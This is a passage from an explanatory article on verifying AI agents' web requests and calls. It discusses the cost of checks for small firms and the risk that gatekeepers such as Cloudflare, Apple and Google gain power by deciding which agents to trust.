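Small firms would have to pay for the checks, but the computing should be cheap. Chowdhury's system, which verifies signed web requests and applies a website's terms to them, added less than a thousandth of a second to each request. Checking documents costs far more because it takes staff time, so it makes sense to require it only above a certain number of calls. The FCC has also asked whether Rich Call Data would be especially hard for smaller phone companies.

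The objection about power is harder to answer, because whoever decides which agents to trust can shut out competitors. Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up, handles more than 20% of the web. Chowdhury reports that from September 15, 2026, Cloudflare blocked AI agents from pages with ads on new websites unless the owner chose otherwise. Apple and Google could gain similar power over phone calls if their assistants decided which calls to put through.

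Open standards let any website check a signature without going through Cloudflare, but they do not stop a large company from ignoring a valid credential or favouring its own agents. A phone maker that rejects calls automatically could at least publish its criteria, tell callers why it rejected them, and let them appeal to someone outside the company.
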